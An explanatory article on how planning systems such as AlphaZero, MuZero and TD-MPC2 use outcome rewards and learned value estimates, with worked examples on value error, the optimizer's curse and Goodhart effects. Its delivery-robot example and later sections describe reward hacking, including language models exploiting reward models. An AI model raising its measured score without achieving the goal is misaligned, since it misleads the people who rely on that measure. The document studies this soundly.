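# Outcome Rewards and Learned Value Estimates in Systems That Plan

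## What is the difference between an outcome reward and a learned value estimate?

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing a course of action by considering possible futures. A chess program compares moves, a delivery robot compares routes, and a language model working on a proof may compare several ways to continue. Each comparison needs a score. Sometimes the score comes from an actual result, such as a won game, a delivered parcel, or a proof that passed a checker. More often the planner has to choose before any such result exists, so it uses a trained network's prediction of how things will turn out.

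An outcome reward is a score computed from what happened, by a rule, program or measurement outside the learned system. A learned value estimate is the network's prediction of that score. Both are single numbers attached to a plan, but an outcome reward requires somebody to carry out the plan or run it in a simulation that matches the world. Researchers disagree about whether a system can learn to plan without outcome rewards and, if not, at what stage it needs them.

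### Rewards, returns and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the field, define its terms. A *state* describes the current situation, fully enough that nothing earlier matters for predicting what comes next. An *action* is a choice available in that state. After each action the environment produces a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy*, written π, maps each state to the probability of taking each action. The *return* is the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which a factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks the later ones:

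Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The *value function* v(s) is the average return from starting in state s and following the policy. Value therefore depends on the policy. For example, a chess position that a grandmaster would win may have a low value when a beginner is playing.

Values in neighbouring states constrain one another, and the Bellman equation expresses the constraint. In words, the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the ways the environment might respond. In symbols, with p(s′, r | s, a) as the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r:

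v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) ]

The second sum runs over every possible next state and reward. Sutton and Barto illustrate the equation with an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with γ set to 0.9. Any move out of one special cell gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge, where random moves often hit the wall, for a reward of −1 each time. The landing cell has a value of −1.3, so the special cell has a value of 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its reward of 10.

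Designers can solve these equations exactly for a small grid, but in larger problems they have to estimate the values. The direct method is to average the returns that followed each state. This average converges on the true value as visits accumulate. Chess has too many states for this method, so designers fit a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states and hope that it generalises. They can also use the Bellman equation to train the estimate for one state on the next reward plus the estimate for a later state, without waiting for the end of the game. This is called bootstrapping, and it saves a lot of time, but it makes part of the training target a guess.

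Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also warn against using the reward to give the agent advice. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, not for capturing pieces, or it may find ways to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. Hints about how to win belong in the initial policy or the initial value function, where the agent can revise them from experience.

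A value function is one kind of *learned evaluator*, which is any trained model that scores states, plans or answers. Another is a *reward model*, which designers train on human or synthetic judgments to stand in for a reward. A *critic* is a learned value function used during training to show which actions did better than expected. A *verifier* checks a finished answer or plan. Its result can serve as an outcome reward if the verifier is an exact program, such as a proof checker, but is an estimate if the verifier is a trained model.

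### Goal tests and heuristics

A planner generates candidate courses of action, or *proposals*, and scores them. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes planning as using a learned or given model of the world to construct imagined trajectories. A system can do this when choosing its next action, or beforehand to improve its policy.

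The distinction between outcome and estimate is older than neural networks. In classical planning, where actions have known effects and the whole state is visible, a task needs little more than a starting state, a goal test and a list of what each action does. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) defines tasks this way in ordinary program code. The goal test returns yes or no. Since there are usually too many reachable states to check them all, the search also uses a *heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, to decide which states to explore next.

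Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, follow a search through a small network of places in which the heuristic is badly wrong about one location, E. It estimates E's distance to the goal as 3, which makes E look very close, but no path leads from E to the goal. They run A*, a search method that always extends the path with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. A* goes to E early, finds no way out, drops it, and eventually returns the shortest path, which has length 11. Under mild conditions, A* is guaranteed to find the shortest path if the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining distance. A greedier method that follows the heuristic alone can circle forever among places that look close. So a bad heuristic can waste time, lead to a needlessly long plan, or prevent the search from finding any plan, but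 it cannot make a failed plan pass the goal test.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write heuristics for thirteen planning domains, together with machine-checked proofs that the heuristics were admissible. For a lift carrying passengers, the heuristic counts two actions for each person waiting (boarding and leaving), one for each person aboard, and one for each floor the lift still has to visit. No single action can lower that count by more than one, so the count never exceeds the true number of steps left. With these heuristics, the planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, against 221 for Scorpion, a state-of-the-art conventional planner. Every plan it returns is valid however good or bad the heuristic is, because validity depends on the rules of the domain and the goal test. The admissibility proof guarantees that the plan is also optimal. Pereira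 and colleagues used a separate program to rebuild the proofs and rerun the planner, rather than rely on the language model's own report that it had succeeded.

The goal test checks a state in the planner's model, so a plan that passes the test works in the world only if the model is right. In a puzzle or a board game, the model is the rules, so this condition is met. But a warehouse robot with an outdated map can find a plan that passes its goal test and then drive into a new wall. When the model is a trained network, reaching the goal in the model is only a prediction that the plan will reach it in the world.

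### Where an outcome signal can enter

An outcome signal can enter a planning system when designers train the evaluator, when the planner scores its proposals, or when something checks the finished result. Many systems have the signal at some of these points but not others.

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero illustrates the difference. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, learned its value estimates from the results of games against itself. As Hamrick and colleagues describe it, MuZero trains its value estimate on several real rewards from the environment, followed by a discounted estimate from its own search. When MuZero chooses a move, it searches through imagined states and adds up predicted rewards and predicted values. The real reward arrives after the move, so it can't affect that choice, but it can be used in the next round of training.

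Google's AlphaEvolve has the outcome reward available when it chooses between candidates. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, describes the system as a clever form of guess-and-check and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can measure every candidate arrangement, so AlphaEvolve can compare them by their actual results and keep the best.

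A software agent may get a reward signal only at the end, when it has chosen its edits on its own judgment and runs the tests. If the tests fail and the agent tries again, the test result becomes a score for one proposal among several, and checking a result is then hard to distinguish from scoring a plan. The main practical constraint is how many attempts the system can make. A program can run its tests a thousand times before anybody uses the code, but a delivery robot cannot try three streets with the same parcel and then choose the best trip unless it has a good simulator.

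### Two errors in one delivery

Suppose the robot has one parcel and three routes. The outcome reward is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not. There is no discounting, so the true value of a route is its chance of success. A trained network scores each route.

| Route | True chance of delivery | Learned score | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.02 |
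| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |

The robot takes route C, the worst of the three, and delivers about 20 of every 100 parcels, where route A would have delivered 60. The network's scores for two of the routes are nearly right, but this doesn't help because the robot takes the route with the highest score. The robot chooses badly because of *value error*, the difference between a learned evaluator's score and the outcome reward it is meant to predict.

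More outcomes can correct a wrong estimate. Twenty trips along C would yield about four deliveries, and updating on those results would pull the network's score for C well below 0.70. Telling A from B takes more data, on the order of two hundred trips along each before a ten-point gap can be distinguished from chance. Overestimates are also easier to correct than underestimates, because the robot drives the routes it overrates and so collects evidence against them. Had the network scored route A at 0.10, the robot would have avoided A and learned nothing about it, unless the designers made it explore. If the designers never feed the results back into the network, the robot will keep choosing C indefinitely.

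Designers usually start from an informal request, such as "deliver parcels promptly when they arrive" in Poole and Mackworth's *Designing Agents*, and then have to determine what counts as a solution. Suppose the company now changes the reward to "parcel scanned as delivered" because scans are easy to record. On routes A and B, every scan matches a delivery. Route C usually ends at a locked gate, close enough to the address for the scanner to accept the location, so the robot gets a scan on 95 trips in 100 but still delivers only 20 parcels.

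A network trained on plenty of scans will score the routes at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.95, with no value error. The robot takes route C again, and this time the results of further trips support that choice. The fault is *reward misspecification*, the difference between the outcome reward and what the designers want. Only a change in the measurement can fix it, such as adding a photograph at the door or a confirmation from the recipient. Taking C is a simple kind of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving the goal.

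The two errors can offset each other. A half-trained network that estimated route C's value at 0.40 would be badly wrong about the scans, but it would send the robot down route A, as the company wants. Further training would correct the estimate, the robot would switch to route C, and the company would lose 40 deliveries in every 100. Predicting the reward more accurately improves the plan only to the extent that the reward tracks the goal.

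Human carriers produce the same mismatch between scan and delivery. The US Postal Service's Office of Inspector General (USPS OIG) audited 72 delivery units during fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and its *Field Operations Service Review* (2025) reports that some carriers scanned packages away from the intended delivery address. A package scanned in the wrong place may still have arrived, but the scan record cannot show whether it did. USPS OIG later found that inaccurate scans made at the unit itself had fallen at 58 of the 72 facilities, but that improper scanning continued at other units around the country.

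### When checking is easier than producing

Outcome rewards are useful largely because judging an answer often takes far less work than finding one. Wei gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, but checking a filled grid is trivial. *Problem Solving as Search*, also by Poole and Mackworth, gives the same reason for search in general: a problem typically comes with a way to recognise a solution but no procedure for finding one.

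NP is a standard family of such problems, in which a correct solution is quick to check. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a tour of a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed tour by following it, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every network that has one. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no such method exists. The same gap between checking and finding can appear in trained models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models built on a small language model to recognise valid Hamiltonian cycles, and found that they could learn to do so without learning to generate them.

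Checking an answer is easier than producing one only for some problems, though, and NP by definition contains only problems where checking is easy. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) identifies the number of correct answers as one factor. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check another answer by comparing the two, so checking is never much harder. As the number of correct answers grows, producing one gets easier, but the checker may still face a borderline case. As an extreme example, writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

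Ordinary tasks vary in the same way. In Wei's comparison, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike observes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people cannot reliably evaluate an entire code base written by a language model, but that if a second model points to a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. That is a good argument for using models to critique each other's work. It does not apply to the claim that no bugs remain. Claims that something is absent are especially hard to check because the checker would have to look everywhere.

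Tests on language models give the general idea some support. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then grade their own solutions step by step. Human annotators supplied the correct grades. The share of steps a model graded correctly was consistently higher than the share it had solved correctly, except on a few problems. This comparison is not very demanding, because a model that approved every step would score exactly its own solving rate. The result therefore shows that the models caught some of their errors, but not how many they missed.

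For facts, the gap between producing an answer and checking one depends on how often they appeared in a model's training data. An earlier test of Qwen-2 found no gap on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts to control how often each one appeared, and found a robust gap, but only within a particular range of exposure. People show the same gap between recalling a name and recognising it.

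Preparation can also make checking faster. An answer key turns grading a competition problem into a comparison, and a good set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading it. Wei then proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. This evidence is somewhat circular because, as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. Still, the time a check takes limits how a planner can use it. A planner can score every proposal it generates with a check that takes a second, but perhaps only the final answer with one that takes a day. Finding out whether a new diet improves people's health takes years, so a planner that has to recommend one this week can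 only use an estimate.

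## How do planning systems tie their value estimates to real outcomes?

Designers usually keep a planner's value estimates close to what happens by training them on results from real play or real movement. Systems differ in how much of the training target is a measured result and how much is another estimate. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, trains its value estimates only on measured results, which are the final outcomes of complete games.

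### AlphaZero learns from finished games

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and a number, v. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines v as an estimate of the game's expected result, where the result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down a growing tree until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated before. The network scores that position, and the search adds the score to a running average for each move along the path. On the way down, the search has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves it has hardly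 tried. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the selection rule for MuZero, which inherited much of its search from AlphaZero. In each position s, the search follows the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(a|s) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for that move, and N is the number of visits. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and rises very slowly as visits accumulate.

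Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a position. It has tried move A 79 times, with an average value of 0.10, and move B 9 times, with an average of 0.05. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2. Under the rule, A scores 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 and B scores 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, so the next simulation goes to B. If B's average stays at 0.05, A scores higher again after eight more visits to B. When the search ends, AlphaZero picks its move according to the visit counts.

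The rules of the game give the search the legal moves at each point in the tree and the exact position after each move. If a simulation reaches checkmate, the rules also give the result. Most simulations stop long before that, so the search has only the value estimate v to score the position they reach.

Real results do most of their work in training. AlphaZero plays games against itself, scores each final position by the rules, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss

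l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the result and the estimate. If v was 0.6 in a position from which AlphaZero went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, and training lowers v for that position and similar ones. Over many games, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average result, which is what a value function should predict. The second term pushes the network's move probabilities p towards π, the share of visits that the search gave each move. The last term discourages large weights. The result of the game therefore trains v directly, but it affects the move probabilities only through searches that v helped to guide.

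The result z records the outcome of a game in which AlphaZero played both sides. A winning position gets a label of −1 if AlphaZero blundered thirty moves later, so each label is noisy and the network needs many games. Positions that never come up in self-play get no labels. The estimates were still very good for the positions that matter in strong play. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, while searching 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

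### MuZero plans with a learned model

AlphaZero works only where someone can program the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward. A third returns move probabilities and a value for any hidden state. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, but on hidden states instead of real positions.

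Schrittwieser and colleagues train the model only to predict rewards, values and policies, so its hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen. They call the aim *value equivalence*, meaning that a plan should earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment. A value-equivalent model of a video game could leave out the scenery.

For Atari games, where an episode can be long and points arrive along the way, the training target for the value at time t is

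zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

The u terms are the n actual rewards from the game, and ν is the search's estimate of the value n steps later. If n = 3, γ = 0.9, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the later estimate is 4, then the target is 0.81 + 0.729 × 4, or about 3.73. If the later state's true value is 2, the target should have been about 2.27, so an error of 2 in the later estimate causes an error of about 1.46 in the target for the earlier state.

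In board games, MuZero trains its value function to predict the final result of the game from every position, as AlphaZero does, without bootstrapping. Unlike AlphaZero, it searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than its searches during training, it still matched a search that used the exact rules. In Atari, more search helped only a little, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, possibly because the model was less accurate there.

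A model is value equivalent only with respect to a particular set of policies, and MuZero's data comes only from policies it has already followed. The model would have to be accurate for all deterministic policies, including ones MuZero has never tried, to guarantee that planning finds the best policy. To test how far the model's accuracy extends, Jinke He and colleagues trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout). They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with those the sequence actually earned.

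Predictions a step or two ahead were close to perfect. Errors grew with the length of the action sequence, even for the agent's own behaviour, and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. On the first two tasks, a model saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. This is a problem for a planner, which is meant to improve on the current policy.

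To test how this affected planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and scored positions by random continuations inside the model, so that the scores depended on the model. When they also removed the policy's move probabilities, the search failed completely on the lander and on Breakout, and on the cart task it did far worse than the same search with the real dynamics. When they restored the move probabilities, search improved slightly on the policy alone in two of the three tasks. Besides saving time, the policy evidently keeps the search near actions that the agent has taken before, where the model is accurate. These findings are consistent with the result in Go, where the search had both a strong policy and a value network trained on final results, but they suggest that MuZero's model is unreliable for evaluating unfamiliar strategies.

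Earlier work had found that planning helped MuZero mainly while it was learning. In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes and not others, and tested them on eight tasks. They set the score of an untrained policy at 0% and that of the full system at 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead when computing its training targets, and chose its actions without search, reached a median of 46.7%. Computing the targets with the full search raised this to 68.5%, and using search only to choose actions during training gave 66.7%. Doing both gave 90.3%, and also using search to choose actions after training added the remaining ten points or so. Only Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum) and Go on a small board depended strongly on search after training.

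Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy's preferences. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with an exact simulator. The value function was then the only learned part still in use, so model errors could not explain the collapse. They concluded that the value function was probably least accurate for actions the policy rarely took. Even with an exact simulator, a planner still needs the value function to evaluate the states those actions lead to.

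### TD-MPC2 and the lookahead bound

Games offer a limited list of moves, but a robot can set each joint to any of a continuous range of forces. TD-MPC2 is a system for controlling simulated robots, and its name stands for temporal difference learning (training by bootstrapping) combined with model predictive control (planning a few steps, taking the first, and planning again). As Spieler and Behnke describe in *Dream-MPC* (2026), it samples 512 action sequences, each three steps long, and runs them through a learned model. It then concentrates its sampling around the best sequences and repeats, usually six times in all. The score of a sequence is

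r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V̂(s₃)

TD-MPC2 estimates a plan's return by adding the rewards its model predicts for the first three steps to a learned *terminal value*, which estimates the return after the third step. The training target for the value function is one observed reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value, so TD-MPC2 relies on bootstrapping much more than AlphaZero does.

| System | Source of future states in the search | Training target for the value |
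|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Exact rules | Final result of the game |
| MuZero, board games | Learned model | Final result of the game |
| MuZero, Atari | Learned model | Several real rewards, then the search's estimate |
| TD-MPC2 | Learned model | One real reward, then the value function's estimate |

A planner with a three-step horizon would be very short-sighted without the terminal value. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (Lowrey, Rajeswaran et al., 2018) describes a simulated humanoid lying on the floor. With a short horizon and no learned value, it quickly sits up and then stays seated, because the planner cannot find the chain of actions that leads to standing. With a learned value, it stands up consistently.

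Lowrey and colleagues also show how planning protects against errors in the value function. Let ε be the largest error in the estimate anywhere, compared with the value of acting optimally. A greedy policy, which looks one step ahead and then trusts the estimate, can fall short of the best possible return by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

A planner that looks H steps ahead with an accurate model can fall short by at most

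2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ)

The error is now multiplied by γᴴ because it enters only at the end of the plan. With γ = 0.99, the greedy bound is 198ε. Looking three steps ahead lowers it to about 65ε, ten steps to 19ε, and a hundred steps to 1.2ε. At short horizons, most of this improvement comes from the denominator, since γᴴ is still close to 1 (0.99³ is about 0.97).

These are worst-case limits, and they are loose for short horizons. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. A bound of 65ε is therefore uninformative once the value function is wrong by more than about 1.5 points in any state, including states the robot will never enter. Real planners often do much better than the bound, so it is more useful for comparing horizons than for predicting performance.

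The bound also assumes that the model is right. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version with separate terms for model error and for the planner's failure to find the best sequence. If the value estimate can be as large as the highest possible return, the model-error term is 2γR_max ε_m / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward and ε_m is the model's worst one-step error. This term does not depend on the horizon H. Looking further ahead therefore gives no protection against a bad model, though it does make the planner less sensitive to a bad value function. Spieler and Behnke found that longer horizons lowered performance on some tasks.

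The bound takes the value function's error, ε, as given, so it also doesn't guarantee that ε will shrink with training. The size of that error depends on which actions the system takes and what it learns from them.

### How planning can block self-correction

Many learning systems correct their overestimates by acting on them. Choosing the highest of many estimates tends to favour those that are too high (the optimizer's curse), so a system that chooses actions this way often tests its worst overestimates first.

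Lin and colleagues use a small example to show how lookahead can interrupt this process. The example has six states, two of which end the episode, and the planner knows all the rewards but overrates one of the end states. When it starts on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always takes the best path and collects a reward of 10, because the rewards within its lookahead outweigh the inflated estimate. It therefore never visits the overrated state, and the estimate stays wrong. When an episode starts on the right, the planner follows the same estimate to the worse ending. A greedy policy would have gone to the overrated state straight away and corrected the estimate.

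The correction in this example is only delayed, but in TD-MPC2 it may never come, because the system has two policies. The planner chooses the actions the system takes, so the stored experience shows the results of those actions. The value function, however, estimates the results of following a separate policy network, and its training targets use that network's actions. Where the two policies choose different actions, the value function has to extrapolate, with few real rewards to correct it. Training also pushes the policy network towards actions with high estimated values, including actions that look good only because the estimate is wrong.

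On each of four tasks, Lin and colleagues compared the value function's estimate at the start of an episode with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone.

| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

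An overestimate of 2,159% means that the network predicted more than twenty times the return it should have. The percentages partly reflect the policy network's low return when it acts alone. In Spieler and Behnke's runs of TD-MPC2 on the same running task, the policy network scored about 8 by itself and 136 with the planner. Dividing by such a small return inflates the percentage, which would be much lower if the error were measured against the planner's return. An estimate twenty times too high is still a problem, because it is added to the end of every plan.

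The evidence for the cause is less complete. Lin and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the planner's performance can exceed the policy network's as errors accumulate, which allows the gap to grow but doesn't prove that it will. They also compare planning horizons of one and three steps on the running task. With one step, the value error grew almost linearly over two million training steps, while with three it grew faster at first and then slowed. If looking ahead were the only obstacle to self-correction, the one-step planner should have had less trouble. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to errors building up faster from one round of training to the next when the horizon is short.

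Their remedy, TD-M(PC)², changes how the policy network is trained but not the planner. It adds a term, in fewer than ten lines of code, that rewards the network for choosing actions that the planner was also likely to choose. The value function is then used less often to evaluate untried actions. The overestimates shrank considerably on all four tasks, and average performance on the humanoid tasks more than doubled. On a second set of seven tasks, with dogs and simpler humanoids, the average gain was slight. A version whose policy network copied the planner, without trying to maximise value, did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tested it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding unfamiliar actions, which supports their diagnosis.

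Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on a dog-running task and found that TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training, though by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and underestimated them by the end. Planning that blocks the correction of overestimates can't alone explain this shift.

Spieler and Behnke also trained TD-MPC2 without its planner, so that the policy network collected all the data. The value errors were small, as expected from the self-correction argument, but the dog ran badly. They then used this value function to score episodes from a much better runner. It gave nearly the same low value to all of them, presumably because its training data included no good running. A value function trained with the planner still underestimated these episodes, but by much less. So during training, the planner kept the system away from some of the states its value function overrated,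 but also found good behaviour that the policy network would have missed.

BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 that trains its policy network to imitate the planner, was the better runner. Its value errors on the dog task were lower than TD-MPC2's, and its policy network relied much less on the planner. On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 with its planner and 367 without it, while BMPC averaged 711 and 706. On eight harder humanoid tasks, BMPC still did much better with the planner, scoring 769 with it and 428 without.

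## Why does harder search find the errors in a learned evaluator?

The delivery robot chose route C because the network overrated it. A planner that picks the plan with the highest score tends to choose overrated plans, even when the evaluator doesn't overrate plans on average. Comparing more plans makes the expected overestimate larger. Whether it also makes the planner's decisions worse depends on how large the errors can be and which plans have them.

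### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even though each estimate is unbiased, or right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the best option's overestimate averages zero. The chosen option's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise in the estimates can change the choice.

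If every plan is worth 0 and the evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is entirely error. It averages 0.56 with two plans, 1.54 with ten, about 2.5 with a hundred and about 3.2 with a thousand.

Real differences between the plans reduce the disappointment. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. With gaps of 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average (the original paper had said 0.22). With gaps of 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07. Shared errors also matter less. If several plans for an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess shifts all their scores together and may not change the ranking.

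### Disappointment without harm

Suppose the true values also vary, with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, and are independent of the errors, which have the same standard deviation. A high score is then equally likely to come from a good plan or a lucky error, so on average half of the score reflects the plan's true value.

| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
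|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Both the disappointment and the true value more than double between the first row and the last. A plan chosen at random would be worth 0, so searching is worthwhile as long as no one takes the winning score to be the plan's true value.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which halves every score in this example. This corrects the planner's expectations without changing its choice, because the ranking stays the same. The choice can change if some estimates are noisier than others. A score of 3 with an error spread of 2 implies a true value of 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error spread of 1 implies a true value of 1. Ben-Haim points out that the method requires knowing the distributions, which is difficult.

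### When more search does harm

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study planners that weight each plan by an exponential function of its score, so that searching harder puts more weight on the top scores. They prove that searching harder raises the average true value if and only if scores and true values are positively correlated *under the current weights*. An evaluator can rank ordinary plans well and still lack this correlation among the few plans it scores highest.

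Heavy-tailed errors are one cause. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution has light tails. If true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a plan that scores 20 most likely has a true value of 10 and an error of 10. If the density of large errors instead falls only as 1/x⁴, an enormous error is far more likely than an enormous true value, and the plan's most likely true value is about 0.2. With the same heavy-tailed errors, a plan that scores 5 most likely has a true value of 1, so past some point a higher score indicates a worse plan.

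Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They assume that errors are independent of true values. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, then as the planner demands higher scores, the average true value of the qualifying plans returns to the average for all plans. If the errors have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit, the qualifying plans' average true value instead grows without limit.

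Developers who train language models against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from a base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It offers little protection against heavy tails. Suppose the base model produces answers scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise behave as before, which would add at least about 10 to the average score. The KL divergence is about 0.15 if t is a thousand and 0.0003 if t is a million, so a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty. This part of the argument doesn't require independence. But it proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely produce a different policy.

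They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found only modest scores, on text that the chatbot would almost never write. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would incur a large KL penalty for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain reward hacking with these two models. An estimate with fixed limits, such as a predicted probability of delivery, cannot have heavy tails.

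Light-tailed errors can also do harm if they are larger for some plans than for others. Networks are usually least accurate far from their training data. For example, a planner might score 1,000 plans, of which 900 resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 100 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. True values average 0 for the familiar plans and −2 for the unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The best familiar score will be about 3.6 and the best unfamiliar score about 5.9, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar plan. Its choice will be worth about −1 on average, which is worse than picking a familiar plan at random. Searching only the familiar plans would yield a choice worth about 2.9 on average.

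More labels reduce such errors, but a planner that searches more widely needs more of them. For rewards that are linear in a plan's features, Bakshi and Bose derive how many labels are enough to certify a gain. This number grows in proportion to the ratio of the proposals' variance to the labelled examples' variance, measured in the direction where that ratio is largest. If the proposals spread twice as widely as the labelled data in some direction, the planner may need four times as many labels.

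Errors can also favour bad plans directly. For example, an evaluator might overrate fast driving, which breaks parcels. With normal distributions, harder search lowers the true value of the chosen plan if the errors are negatively correlated with true value and have a large enough spread. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, errors have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6, each extra point of score lowers true value by about 0.08 points on average. If the errors had the same spread as the true values, even a strong negative correlation could not make higher scores predict lower true values.

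### How much gain can a planner guarantee?

Bakshi and Bose also give a bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. A planner has N proposals, and choosing one at random gives each a weight w of 1. Searching changes the weights but keeps their average at 1, so committing to a single plan gives it a weight of N and the others 0. The distance moved from random choice is

s = √(average of (w − 1)²)

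which is the square root of a quantity called the chi-squared divergence. The estimated gain is the amount by which the search raises the average score, and the true gain is the amount by which it raises the average true value. If σₑ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals, then

|estimated gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ · s

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality once. The difference between the two gains is the average of (w − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean, and this average cannot exceed the product of the spreads of w and the error. An error that all the proposals share has no effect, because its deviation from the mean is zero.

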